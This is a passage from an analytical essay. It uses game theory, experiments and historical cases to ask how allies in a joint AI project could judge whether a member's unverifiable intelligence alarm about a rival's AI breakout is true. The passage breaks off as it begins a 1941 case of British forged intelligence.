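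Keeping intelligence private often makes this worse, because each country worries that the other has seen something alarming and will invest. In Jensen's main example, the damage is the sum of the two signals, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If defences cost 0.6 and halve the chance of success, Jensen's equations imply that each country invests when its own signal is above 0.37, so both hold back in only 14% of cases. If they pooled their signals, both would hold back in 68%.

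Keeping signals private can help when defences are expensive compared with the damage the countries expected beforehand. At a cost between about 0.72 and 0.75, two countries with moderately worrying signals may both hold back. If they pooled their signals, both would invest, even though they would do better not to.

Jensen then lets the countries communicate before they decide. Each always wants the other to hold back, so each wants to appear unworried. If they can make only claims that can't be verified (cheap talk), full sharing is impossible, because a country that had seen a serious threat would gain by reporting a mild one. If each can verify what the other shows, full sharing is possible. A country with a very low signal shows it, and one with a slightly higher signal then shows that too, so that the other will not assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each higher signal,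 so a country that shows nothing is assumed to have seen the gravest threat.

In this model, the reporting country is tempted to understate the threat because an alarmed neighbour does something that harms it. In the opening scene, a member is tempted to overstate the threat, so its partners can infer from silence that the threat is mild. But if a rival were trying to steal the joint AI project's weights, a member might play down the danger so that its partners' data centres remained easier targets than its own.

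If partners do not know whether the member wants a higher or lower response, they cannot tell whether its silence hides a low finding or a high one. Suppose it is equally likely to want the highest possible response or the lowest, and everyone knows it has a finding. In one equilibrium, a member that wants to alarm hides findings below 0.5, a member that wants to reassure hides findings above 0.5, and partners who see nothing stay at 0.5. The member therefore hides half of all findings, even though partners can check anything it shows them.

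Jensen's result for verifiable sharing also assumes that each country knows the other has a signal and loses nothing by sharing its own. Jensen thinks verifiable sharing is a better fit for the US and the UK, and cheap talk for the US and Pakistan. Close allies are more willing to reveal the secret details that make evidence checkable, and have more to lose if a partner catches them in a lie. But a country that trusts a report because its ally has a reputation to protect has not checked the evidence, so an ally willing to risk that reputation could still invent the report.

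### How far partners can check different kinds of intelligence

Most intelligence can be checked only in part. Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, notes that secrecy about sources makes it hard to detect when a state has misrepresented its intelligence. He suggests that recipients ask for some of the raw information behind a conclusion and compare it with their own. How much this helps depends on the kind of evidence, which the table ranks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

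| Evidence | What partners could test | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of a site they can locate | Whether their own or commercial images show the same thing | What happens inside, and what other sites look like |
| Raw intercepts | The translation, the context and the fit with their own intercepts | Whether the recording is genuine, whether the speaker was right, and what else the member recorded |
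| Access to a human source | Whether the person answers consistently and knows what someone in that job should know | Whether the person is lying or the member has coached them |
| A finished assessment | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence it describes | Whether that evidence exists, and what the authors left out |

Images rank first because partners can take their own. Raw intercepts need more interpretation than they may seem to. Walsh quotes the intelligence scholar Michael Herman, who points out that military messages use specialised language and conversations are full of half-stated meanings. Even with the full recording, a partner without analysts who know the rival's language and jargon might have to accept the member's reading.

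Human sources are harder to classify, because talking to a person is very different from reading a report of what they said. Jensen observes that a country usually cannot prove to another that it has not altered what an informant told it. Letting the ally talk to the informant directly would solve that problem, but it endangers the informant more than any other kind of sharing. It would also confirm only what the informant says, which may be wrong.

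Walsh thinks that analysis may be easier to manipulate than the information it is based on, and policymakers usually read finished assessments. To check an assessment for omissions, partners would need to see some of the material that was left out.

The evidence that partners can check most easily may not answer their main question. The BBC reports that before the invasion of Ukraine, satellite images revealed the Russian build-up but gave analysts little understanding of what Moscow intended. Secret sources provided that understanding, but some allies remained sceptical, partly because the US and Britain could not share those sources. In a warning about AI, images could similarly prove that a rival had built a large data centre, while the claim that breakout was four months away still depended on one person whom the partners could not meet.

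## Can costly action or a record of honesty make an alarm believable?

Partners who cannot inspect the evidence for an alarm can still look at what the member raising it gives up to persuade them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such a sacrifice is informative. In his example, an employer cannot tell applicants worth 1 to the firm from applicants worth 2. Education does not make applicants more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive ones 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, in effort and money combined. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

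If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, a less productive applicant would spend 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, and so does not study. A more productive applicant would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, and so studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

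### How much a concession has to cost

Suppose a suspension is worth 10 to the member if its alarm is true, because the member gains both control and protection from the rival, and 4 if the alarm is false, because it gains only control. The member offers a concession along with the alarm, such as giving up part of its revenue from the project. If the concession costs 7, the member comes out 3 ahead when the alarm is true and 3 behind when it is false. Any cost between 4 and 10 would separate true alarms from false ones.

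Now suppose the member cares only about control, and the suspension is worth 10 to it whether or not the alarm is true. If a sacrifice would be the same size in both cases, the member would accept it below 10 and refuse it above 10, so even a very large sacrifice would not show that the alarm was true. Partners should therefore ask whether the member would have lost more by making a concession, or gained less from it, if the alarm had been false.

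A concession that is too small to separate the two cases can still be informative. Suppose the values are again 10 and 4, the concession costs 3, the partners' prior is 10%, and they approve only if breakout is at least as likely as not. In equilibrium, the member always raises a true alarm and raises a false one in a ninth of the cases where it could. Partners who hear an alarm are then 50% sure it is true, and they approve three times in four. A member with a false alarm expects to gain 3 from approval and lose 3 on the concession, so it has no reason to lie more often. If the concession cost 1, partners would approve only one time in four. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find the same pattern when one group takes a costly action to reassure another that it is peaceful. Aggressive groups imitate the reassurance just often enough to leave the receiver undecided, and the receiver becomes more willing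 to cooperate as the cost rises, until the cost is so high that no group takes the action.

Demanding a sacrifice can also hurt an honest member needlessly. In Spence's example, requiring 1.9 units of education separates applicants no better than requiring 1.1, but costs the productive ones much more. They may even be better off if nobody signals. If three quarters of applicants are productive and the employer cannot tell which, everyone earns 1.75. With a requirement of 1.1 units, a productive applicant earns 2 but spends 0.55 on education, keeping only 1.45. Similarly, partners who already have good reason to trust a member may do better to accept its word.

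Making an alarm believable can waste a lot of wealth when the partners choose how long a suspension to grant. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) describes earlier work by Austen-Smith and Banks in which a speaker reveals everything by destroying enough of its own wealth. This works because a member facing a graver threat values a longer suspension more. In the model with a bias of 0.05, the member would have to destroy an amount equal to a tenth of the rival's progress. Its expected loss would be 0.0525, against 0.0184 if it reported in three grades and destroyed nothing, so it would prefer the vaguer report. It could give the wealth to its partners instead, but they might then approve the suspension for the money.

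### Paying now or risking a penalty later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by spending resources up front, for example on mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands, so that they suffer only if they fail to follow through, for example because voters punish them for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

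Fearon's leaders want to show what they will do, while a member raising an alarm wants to show what a rival has already done. A penalty that depends on the truth is therefore more useful than a sunk cost. A member that spends 5 before the vote loses it whether the alarm is true or false, but one that agrees to pay if the alarm proves false expects to lose more by lying. Such a penalty carries a danger similar to the one Fearon found, because a president who had staked his office on an alarm would have a strong reason to resist new evidence against it.

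Real actions often do more than send a signal. Mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) included both effects in one model and found that bluffing became possible again. In a joint AI project, a member might move thousands of its own chips into the project before the vote. That would look like a sacrifice, but it could also strengthen a member that meant to take control.

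*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds signals whose upfront costs a state can recover by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US evacuated the families of its personnel from its base at Guantánamo. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparations are largely wasted unless war comes, in which case they reduce the harm.

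Partners could look for similar behaviour behind an alarm about AI. A government that believed a rival was four months from breakout would probably be rushing to protect its power grid, banks and military networks from AI-assisted attacks. If it asked for a suspension and did none of this, its partners would have reason to doubt that it believed its own report. Seeing these preparations would be weaker evidence that the alarm was true, because an honestly mistaken member would prepare too, and a member planning to seize the project might want better defences anyway.

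The evidence that audiences respond to costly signals is mixed. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat of war, after telling them that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for every type of signal. A cost of 2 did so only when the country had paid in advance and would recover the money by following through. The participants were members of the public judging a threat, so the results may not apply to ministers judging an intelligence claim. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but those who received it were no more likely to give way. Quek also cites Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that leaders' fear of punishment at home was crucial in any of them.

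### A bond that the member can forfeit

A refundable bond can work even when the member wants the suspension equally whether or not its alarm is true. Suppose the suspension is worth 6 to the member either way. The member posts a bond, B, and loses it if a later review finds that breakout was not near when the alarm was raised. If the review is right 90% of the time, a member that lies expects to lose 0.9B, and one that tells the truth expects to lose 0.1B. The bond deters lying if 0.9B is more than 6, and a truthful member still gains from raising the alarm if 0.1B is less than 6. Any bond between 6.7 and 60 meets both conditions.

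| Accuracy of the review | Smallest bond that deters a false alarm | Largest bond a truthful member would post |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 | 60 |
| 75% | 8 | 24 |
| 60% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 |

At 50% the review is no better than a coin toss, and no bond can separate the two cases.

The wide range at 90% assumes that the member knows the truth, so it makes the choice of bond look easier than it is. If the member's analysts give breakout a probability p, it expects to forfeit the bond with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. It then raises the alarm only if p is above about 38% with a bond of 10, 75% with a bond of 20, and about 94% with a bond of 40. Partners who would want a suspension whenever breakout was more likely than not should therefore set the bond at 12. A much larger bond would still let a member that was certain raise the alarm, but it would deter most of the warnings an intelligence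 service can give.

The review may also reject true alarms more often than it accepts false ones. If the suspension works, the rival may slow down or change its plans, and a true alarm may then look false. A rival might also delay on purpose to discredit the member, as in Kolb and Conitzer's model. If the review catches 90% of false alarms but wrongly rejects 40% of true ones, the largest bond a truthful member would post falls from 60 to 15. The reviewers would have to judge how close the rival was to a breakout on the day of the alarm, since the absence of a breakout six months later would not show that the alarm was false.

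#### Who could hold the bond?

A member that kept its own bond would be offering only a promise to pay. If its partners held the bond and also reviewed the alarm, they would profit from ruling against the member, so an honest member would have reason to refuse to post one. A safer arrangement would have one body hold the bond and another judge the alarm, with neither gaining from a forfeit. The money might be held in a neutral country, though a powerful member could put pressure on that country too.

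The bond could instead consist of votes. Under Forethought's plan, the US would have 52% of them, so forfeiting five percentage points would end its power to make ordinary decisions alone. But votes are a poor bond if the member can use the suspension to make voting irrelevant, because they have value only if the project's rules survive.

#### Would a review still matter after a breakout?

If the rival did break out, the alliance might be too weak or too busy to hold a review. That does little harm to the bond, because a member that had told the truth would not have to forfeit anything. The bond has to work when the alarm was false, and in that case there has been no breakout to prevent the review.

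The greater danger is a breakout by the member itself. Suppose it raises a false alarm, uses the suspension to take control of the project, and then has to honour an adverse review only one time in ten. The smallest bond that would deter the lie rises from 6.7 to 67. A truthful member that would respect every verdict, even a wrong one, would still post no more than 60, so no bond would work. Control of the most advanced AI might also be worth far more than 6. A bond could therefore discourage a member from exaggerating to get its way for a few months, but partners could not count on it to stop a member that expected to escape their judgement.

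### When lying itself is expensive

Lying may hurt a member even without a bond. Kartik mentions penalties if a later check exposes the lie, the effort of falsifying material, and people's dislike of lying. In his model, these burdens grow with the size of the lie, but the speaker still exaggerates and the listener discounts the claim accordingly. If the speaker then told the truth, the listener would discount that too and underestimate the threat.

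In Kartik's model, applied to the alliance with a bias of 0.05, partners learn much more than they do from cheap talk. Suppose the member's penalty for exaggerating is a quarter of the square of the exaggeration. When the rival's progress is 0.50, the member reports about 0.69, and its partners correctly infer 0.50. The exaggeration approaches 0.20 as progress rises, so the report reaches the maximum when progress is about 0.80. Partners can infer the rival's exact progress below that point, but above it they learn only that the rival is in the top fifth of the scale. With cheap talk, the top grade covered more than half of the scale.

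The gravest alarms are again the least precise. The correction also depends on knowing how much lying harms the member. If exaggeration harmed the member four times as much, it would add only about 0.05. Partners who wrongly assumed this greater harm would subtract too little and grant a suspension nearly two months too long.

In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) considers speakers who are worse off when they depart from a private anchor, such as a financial analyst who publishes a price target that differs from their own model's result. In an intelligence service, the anchor might be the estimate that analysts wrote before ministers became involved. Partners would not see it, but a minister who went far beyond it might provoke resignations or a leak.

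Bertomeu finds that even a very small cost of this kind can bring the listener close to the whole truth, while a cost of exactly zero reduces the model to cheap talk. When the cost is small, speakers exaggerate so much that the differences between their claims become large compared with the differences between their anchors, and the listener can work out what each speaker knows. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's result about slightly unequal message costs also implies that a message can be partly informative even when sending it costs very little.

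A mild penalty for lying may not be enough for an alliance. Bertomeu's result requires that a larger claim always be possible, but a member cannot say that a rival is less than zero months from breakout. The total penalty for exaggerating is also large, even though each step adds little to it. When the two sides' interests are close, everyone in the model prefers cheap talk alone to having the anchored reports as well. A service that merely leaves out awkward evidence may depart very little from its analysts' written figure, so it might avoid most of the penalty.

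### What a record of honesty is worth

Spence observes that job applicants need costly signals partly because they appear in the market too rarely to build reputations. Allies can build reputations because they deal with each other for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when that person benefits from a lie that would "cash in" on this credibility.

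The temptation is easy to calculate. Let v be what credibility is worth to the member in each period, and let d be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If one lie would destroy its credibility for good, the member stands to lose

dv + d²v + d³v + ... = dv/(1 − d)

A government stays honest as long as a lie would gain it no more than this limit. With v at 1 and d at 0.9, the limit is 9, so the government would lie for a suspension worth 10 but not for one worth 6. A government that thinks mainly about the next election might have a d of 0.5, and would then lie for anything worth more than 1.

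The limit falls if partners might not catch the lie or might forgive it. If they catch it 60% of the time, the limit drops from 9 to 5.4, which is no longer enough to protect a suspension worth 6. If they always catch it but start listening again after three periods, the limit drops to 2.4. Forgiveness is likely when partners depend on the member's intelligence, because ignoring it also hurts them. The invasion of Iraq damaged American and British credibility, but it did not end their allies' dependence on their satellites.

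Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states are usually honest in diplomacy because credibility is useful to them later. A state may even concede a lesser issue on which a bluff could have succeeded, so that it will be believed on a greater one. If she is right, a member of a joint AI project would have reason not to exaggerate routine threats, and its partners would have some reason to take notice when a member that seldom raised alarms did so.

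A reputation can also distort honest reports. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris considers an adviser who shares the listener's interests but fears seeming biased. Suppose the partners are 80% sure that the member is sincere. A sincere member truthfully reports its intelligence, which is right 90% of the time, while a member that wants control always raises the alarm. If the alarm proves true, the partners' confidence in the member still falls to 78%, and if it proves false, confidence falls to 29%. But if the member raises no alarm, they become certain that it is sincere, even if the rival then breaks out. A sincere member that cared enough about its future influence might therefore withhold a real warning. Morris shows that an adviser's concern for reputation can be strong enough to make the current advice worthless.

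Publicity increases both the penalty and the distortion. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, news of a costly peace offer can leak. A leaked success can lead later generations to cooperate permanently, while a leaked failure can cause permanent distrust. The same circumstances can produce either outcome, depending on how the groups interpret the news. Public pledges are therefore better only if audiences can be relied on to forgive past conflict after a single leaked success. Otherwise, private channels are better. A public alarm that turned out to be an honest mistake could do similar damage in an alliance, long after the officials responsible had retired.

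### When the stake may be the last one

A member's record of honest reports may not make its request for a veto suspension believable, because the suspension could let it take control of the project, and it might then no longer need its partners to believe it. Suppose lying would gain the member 6 and its future credibility is worth 9, but there is an 80% chance that it would not need that credibility after the suspension. Its expected loss from lying would be only 1.8, much less than its gain. In this example, reputation stops deterring the lie once that chance is above one third.

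A long record of honesty gives partners less protection against a false alarm than its length suggests, because an opportunistic member would also have been honest when less was at stake. Suppose partners begin with even odds that the member is sincere, and an opportunist would have reported honestly on each routine matter 80% of the time. After ten honest reports, partners can be 90% sure that the member is sincere. But if an opportunist would always have been honest about routine matters, to save its credibility for something bigger, the odds stay even no matter how many honest routine reports the member has made.

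The problem can extend to earlier reports. Suppose everyone knows that the member will make exactly ten reports. It has no credibility to protect after the tenth, so partners do not trust that one. The member then has nothing to lose by lying in the ninth, and the same argument applies to every report before it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that even a small doubt about a player's motives can overturn this conclusion, because the player may then gain by building a reputation early on. If partners think that the member might be honest by nature, an opportunistic member has a reason to act honestly. That reason weakens as the last report approaches, however, so the result helps more to explain why a member was honest for years than to show that it will be honest about the suspension.

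There are better reasons to trust a member at such a moment. It may not know that the stake is the last one, since its attempt to take control could fail. It also needs credibility outside the project, in trade and in its military alliances. If that credibility were worth another 1 per period and would survive the suspension, a lie would put 10.8 at risk instead of 1.8, and the member would tell the truth. This argument is weakest if the AI is powerful enough to make the member's other alliances unnecessary as well.

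Analysts who would have to sign a false report may also have careers, consciences and legal duties to consider, even when the state gains control of a project. They can resign or talk to a partner's officials. But partners should not rely on this too heavily, because in the case of the Gulf of Tonkin intercepts, staff inside the intelligence agency kept most of the evidence out of their summaries.

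Partners can learn more from a few reports that went against a member's interests than from a long run of easy ones. Suppose the member once told them that a threat had receded, although this lost it funding it badly wanted for its own programme. If an opportunist would have been honest in that situation only one time in five, this single report multiplies the odds that the member is sincere by 5. Seven routine reports, in which an opportunist would be honest 80% of the time, multiply the odds by about 4.8. The single report would be even stronger evidence if the funding at stake had been close to what the member would now gain from the suspension.

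Partners can also reduce the stake. Suppose they granted one month at a time, each worth 1 to the member, and could catch a false alarm before renewing. Then even the remaining 1.8 of credibility would outweigh the gain from lying. This works only if a month is too short for the member to take control or copy the model's weights, because after doing either it would not need a second month.

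## Do several reports and the voting rule bring out the truth?

Partners need not depend on one member's word if a second member also watches the rival. How much the second report adds depends on what that member wants. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting both always helps the decision-maker if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never does if they are biased in the same direction.

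### A second member that knows the truth

Suppose again that the rival's progress runs from 0 to 1 and that partners want a response equal to it. Two members know the exact figure, and each wants a response 0.05 higher. If they report at the same time, the partners can match their response to the lower report. If one member exaggerates, the other's honest report still sets the response, so neither gains by exaggerating alone and both tell the truth.

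This arrangement is fragile. If the members report in turn and the first says 0.55 when the truth is 0.50, the second repeats the figure because it also wants 0.55. Two members that agree on a false figure beforehand can do the same even if they report simultaneously.

Honest mistakes also undermine truthful reporting. Suppose each member very occasionally misreads the rival completely. Partners who hear 0.50 from one member and 0.70 from the other know that one is probably mistaken, but not which, so their best response is 0.60. A member that wants 0.55 when the truth is 0.50 can therefore get it by reporting 0.60. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) shows that when the question has a single scale, even a tiny chance of such errors rules out equilibria in which two experts reveal everything.

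A member with the opposite bias can punish an exaggeration instead of repeating it. Suppose the second member wants a response 0.05 lower than its partners do, perhaps because it sells chip-making equipment to the rival. The partners accept the first member's figure unless the second disputes it, in which case they subtract 0.10. If the truth is 0.50 and the first member reports it honestly, the second gains nothing by disputing it, since 0.50 and 0.40 are equally far from the 0.45 it wants. If the first member says 0.55, the second disputes it and gets 0.45. The first member wanted 0.55, so it ends up 0.10 short, compared with 0.05 if it had been honest.

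The first member can get around this rule with a bigger lie. If it says 0.65 and the second member disputes this, the subtraction gives it exactly 0.55. Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium reveals all the information when each expert speaks once, but that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal it if the experts' biases are opposed. Partners who can choose whom to consult should therefore look for a member that would lose from a suspension, and let it and the first member answer each other.

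### Questions with more than one part

Two members can reveal much more when partners have two decisions to make rather than one. Battaglini's opening example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups supplied a lot of information about health and almost ignored jobs, while their opponents talked mostly about jobs. Both sides were strongly biased, but together they told the House a good deal.

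In Battaglini's model, the decision-maker asks each expert only about the part of the question on which that expert has no reason to mislead. Suppose the rival's progress is 0.7 on chips and 0.4 on software, and the partners want a separate response to each. The US wants both responses to be 0.1 higher. The Netherlands wants the response on chips to be 0.2 lower and agrees with its partners about software. The partners ask the US for the chips figure and the Netherlands for the total, which is 1.1. They then subtract the chips figure from the total to get the software figure.

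If the US adds 0.1 to chips, the response on software falls by 0.1, because the Dutch total stays the same. The US gains on one response but loses more on the other, since large errors hurt it disproportionately. If the Netherlands changes the total, only the response on software moves, and the Netherlands already agrees with its partners about software. Both countries therefore tell the truth, and would even if their biases were ten times as large. Battaglini concludes in the published version (2002) that full revelation is generally possible with two or more experts, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision-maker's.

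The result still holds under the rare errors that destroy honesty on a single scale, but it fails if the members collude. In the example, the US and the Netherlands could agree to report 0.68 for chips and 1.13 for the total. The partners would respond with 0.68 and 0.45, which both members prefer to the honest outcome. The method also fails if the two biases point along the same line, such as when both members care only about the length of a suspension. Battaglini lets the state take any value, but on a scale from 0 to 1, two reports can imply an impossible figure, and partners then have to decide whom to disbelieve.

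Laboratory results support the basic idea. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), two senders advised a receiver on a question with two parts, each with two possible answers. Receivers could extract more information from two senders than from one. The amount depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on one part of the question, and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

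To work for a veto suspension, the method would need a second decision on which the largest member's interests conflicted with its wish for control. A simple vote on whether to suspend the veto doesn't include such a decision.

### Two reports from one source

Real services see a rival imperfectly, so a second report may also correct mistakes in the first. Suppose partners put the prior probability of breakout at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. One service raises the alarm, and partners judge its report to have a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 19, or 17%. If a second service reports the same from a separate source, also with a ratio of 4, the odds become 16 to 19, or 46%.

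If both reports come from the same person, the second adds nothing and the answer stays at 17%. Counting that person as two sources is called circular reporting, and it can happen without anyone lying. For example, the US tells Britain and the Netherlands what its informant said. Britain puts the claim into its own assessment, but originator control stops it from naming the source. The Dutch then read what looks like British confirmation. If Germany passes on the claim too, a reader who counts three sources will get 77%.

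Partners often cannot be sure whether two reports share a source. Suppose a source raises the alarm 80% of the time when breakout is near and 20% of the time when it is not, which gives the ratio of 4.

| Chance that both reports share one source | Probability of breakout after both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 46% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a 10% chance that two reports share a source removes more than a quarter of what the second report would have added. Two reports from the same source are both wrong whenever that source is wrong, which happens far more often than two separate sources both being wrong. So when two reports agree, they are much more likely to share a source if they are wrong than if they are right.

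Different informants can also share an error, for example if both heard the same manager boasting. But agreement alone is no sign of a common source, because two good services watching the same rival should often agree. Partners need to ask whether a mistake by one service would make the same mistake by the other more likely.

A second service's silence can also be informative. If Britain had equally good access of its own and would have reported an alarm, its silence cancels the American report and returns the probability to 5%. But support from a second member that wants the suspension whatever the truth adds no information, even if that member has its own source.

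### Honesty in a larger alliance

Each added member brings more evidence but also its own interests. *On Information Aggregation in International Alliances* (Venkatesh 2018) models allies that each receive one clue about a threat, either alarming or reassuring. They announce their clues publicly and then decide how much to contribute to a common effort. One member's contribution partly replaces another's, and the members want different levels of effort.

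Limits on contributions give members a reason to lie. Without limits, everyone would be honest, because each member could get the result it wanted by adjusting its own contribution. A hawk already contributing all it can may hide a reassuring clue so that the others do more, and a dove already contributing nothing may hide an alarming one so that the others do less.

The largest bias that still allows everyone to be honest shrinks quickly as the alliance grows. Suppose each member gives the others' contributions half the weight of its own, contributions run from 0 to 1, and only one member has a bias. Venkatesh's condition then implies that everyone can be honest if that bias is at most 0.25 in an alliance of two, 0.057 in an alliance of five and 0.020 in an alliance of nine. In a larger alliance, the hawk's own contribution makes up less of the total, so the hawk reaches the limit on its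 contribution sooner.

A second paper, *Communication and Commitment with Constraints in International Alliances* (Venkatesh, 2018), studies an alliance with one informed and one uninformed member. In its main example, the informed member has a bias of 0.4 and would like to contribute 0.8 more than the level of the threat, which runs from 0 to 1. If it can contribute up to 1.8, it reveals everything. If its limit is 1, it reports threats up to 0.2 truthfully and sends the same message for all graver ones. If its limit is below 0.8, it reveals nothing.

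Both members do better if the uninformed one commits in advance to how it will respond to each report, with a ceiling on what it will contribute. They gain most when limits are tight and their interests are far apart. Partners in a joint AI project might similarly agree, before any alarm, how much extra computing power to release at each level of threat.

These models fit cases where a member raises an alarm to get chips or money, because a member with plenty of its own has less need to frighten its partners into supplying more. They fit less well when the member wants control, because that requires its partners' consent, however many chips it owns.

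### Voting without talking

Partners may each have some evidence of their own, and a vote is one way to combine it. A stricter voting rule may not prevent false alarms from succeeding. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) shows that under a unanimity rule, jurors who vote strategically may often convict the innocent as well as acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants.

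The same can happen with a suspension. Suppose the eight partners in Forethought's plan each have one independent finding that is right 70% of the time. Before these findings, breakout is as likely as not, and all eight want the suspension if breakout is more likely than not. They vote without comparing findings, and all eight must agree.

A partner with a reassuring finding knows that its vote matters only if the other seven approve. If those seven voted according to their findings, their evidence would far outweigh its own, so it should approve too. But if everyone ignored reassuring findings, approval by the other seven would not be evidence that the alarm was true. In equilibrium, a partner with a reassuring finding still approves 74% of the time. Together, the partners approve 20% of false alarms and only 52% of true ones.

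If five of the eight votes are enough for approval, each partner can vote according to its own finding. The partners then approve 6% of false alarms and 81% of true ones, so the looser rule produces fewer errors of both kinds.

### Debate before the vote

Real partners would talk before voting, which can remove this problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) argues that unanimity can minimise mistakes when jurors can communicate or when a split jury leads to a mistrial. Coughlan models the jurors' debate as a straw poll. If the jurors would all agree after pooling their evidence, they can report it honestly and reach the right verdict under any voting rule. If they have different standards of proof and know it, no voting rule will get them all to report honestly.

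In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) find that members' uncertainty about each other's standards can make honest debate possible under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

Their example has three jurors, who could equally be three partners voting on a suspension. Each has one finding. A wary partner would approve only if all three findings were alarming, and an eager one would approve if at least one was. None of them knows whether the others are wary or eager.

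If approval must be unanimous, an eager partner with a reassuring finding does better by calling it alarming. Its report can change the result only when the other two findings are alarming and at least one of the other partners is wary, and in that case it wants approval. Exaggerating is safe because the partner can still vote no if the debate shows that all the findings are reassuring.

Under majority rule, an eager partner's exaggeration can backfire. If the other two partners are also eager and all three findings are reassuring, a false report would lead those two to approve a suspension that nobody would want if they knew the facts. The partner has to weigh this risk against the chance of winning over two wary partners. By Austen-Smith and Feddersen's reasoning, if findings are right 80% of the time, all three can be honest when any other partner has between about a 36% and 64% chance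 of being wary.

They conclude that asking a group's members to declare their interests before a debate can prevent full honesty, which requires some doubt about those interests unless everyone wants the same thing. Partners in a joint AI project could not count on that doubt, because they would probably know that its largest member stood to gain control.

Mathis (2011) extends the model to members who can prove what they know, and finds that the comparison reverses, with unanimity encouraging full disclosure better than other rules. A wary partner with a veto can safely show an alarming finding, because no suspension can pass without its consent. The others therefore take silence to mean that the finding is reassuring, so hiding it is pointless and partners disclose everything, as Grossman's seller of apples did. Under majority rule, a silent partner could be hiding either kind of finding.

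#### How much does the rule matter once people talk?

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, reply that debate makes a wide range of voting rules equivalent. Suppose a group talks, settles on a decision and then votes for it unanimously. If the rule requires more than one vote but fewer than all, no single person can change the result by voting differently. The group can therefore reach the same outcomes under any of these rules. The argument does not extend to unanimity, where one person can still block the decision.

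Equivalence concerns the outcomes a group could achieve and doesn't predict which one it will reach. It also allows people to vote against their own preferences when their votes make no difference. Gerardi and Yariv identify two conditions under which the result holds even if nobody casts a vote that could only harm them.

Experiments suggest that discussion matters more than the voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared groups deciding by simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, much as the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced those differences and made decisions more efficient in every case. Participants generally used public messages to reveal what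 they knew, even though, in theory, some of them had reasons not to.

This is good evidence that people are more honest than strategic models predict, but it is weaker evidence about ministers, who answer to governments at home and would have far more to gain from lying than laboratory participants do.

### When a few members can block

The rules in Forethought's plan fall between majority rule and unanimity. The US can block a major decision alone, so it would be in the position of the eager partner with a veto. It could overstate its evidence without risking that its partners would impose a suspension it did not want. Removing its veto would create that risk, but would not restrain a US that wanted the suspension in every case.

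The other eight have less freedom to exaggerate. The US and any five of them can approve a suspension, so a partner that overstated its evidence might help pass one that it would have opposed on the facts. Giving every partner a veto would protect each from being outvoted but would also remove this reason for honesty. Four partners that always voted together could block any suspension, so as a group they would be as free to exaggerate as a partner with a veto.

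The case for individual vetoes is stronger if partners can check one another's evidence, as in Mathis's model. It is also stronger if partners fear a seizure of control more than a missed warning, since a veto protects even a partner that has learned nothing from the debate.

Gerardi and Yariv's result suggests that, after open discussion, it may matter little whether the US needs the votes of five partners or six. Whether those partners have independent intelligence to share matters more. The example in which five votes out of eight worked well assumed eight independent findings. If all eight partners relied on the same American finding, right 70% of the time, they would approve 30% of false alarms and 70% of true ones, whether the rule required one vote or eight.

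## When have allies deceived one another, and when have they dismissed a true warning?

Governments have often had to depend on one ally's intelligence, though never over a joint AI project. In each of the five cases below, an ally had to judge evidence about a rival without being able to check it fully. The first alarm was based on forgeries and the second on a source who had lied. The third and fourth were largely right, and the fifth concerned a decision that outsiders could not see.

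### Britain's forgeries, 1941

By the spring of 1941 Germany had occupied France and was bombing London, and Britain badly wanted the US to enter the war. The US had passed a law allowing military aid, but President Roosevelt had not declared war and had gone back on promises to escort British ships, according to Colgate University. Churchill, the prime minister, authorised British intelligence to give the Americans a letter and a map that British intelligence had forged.

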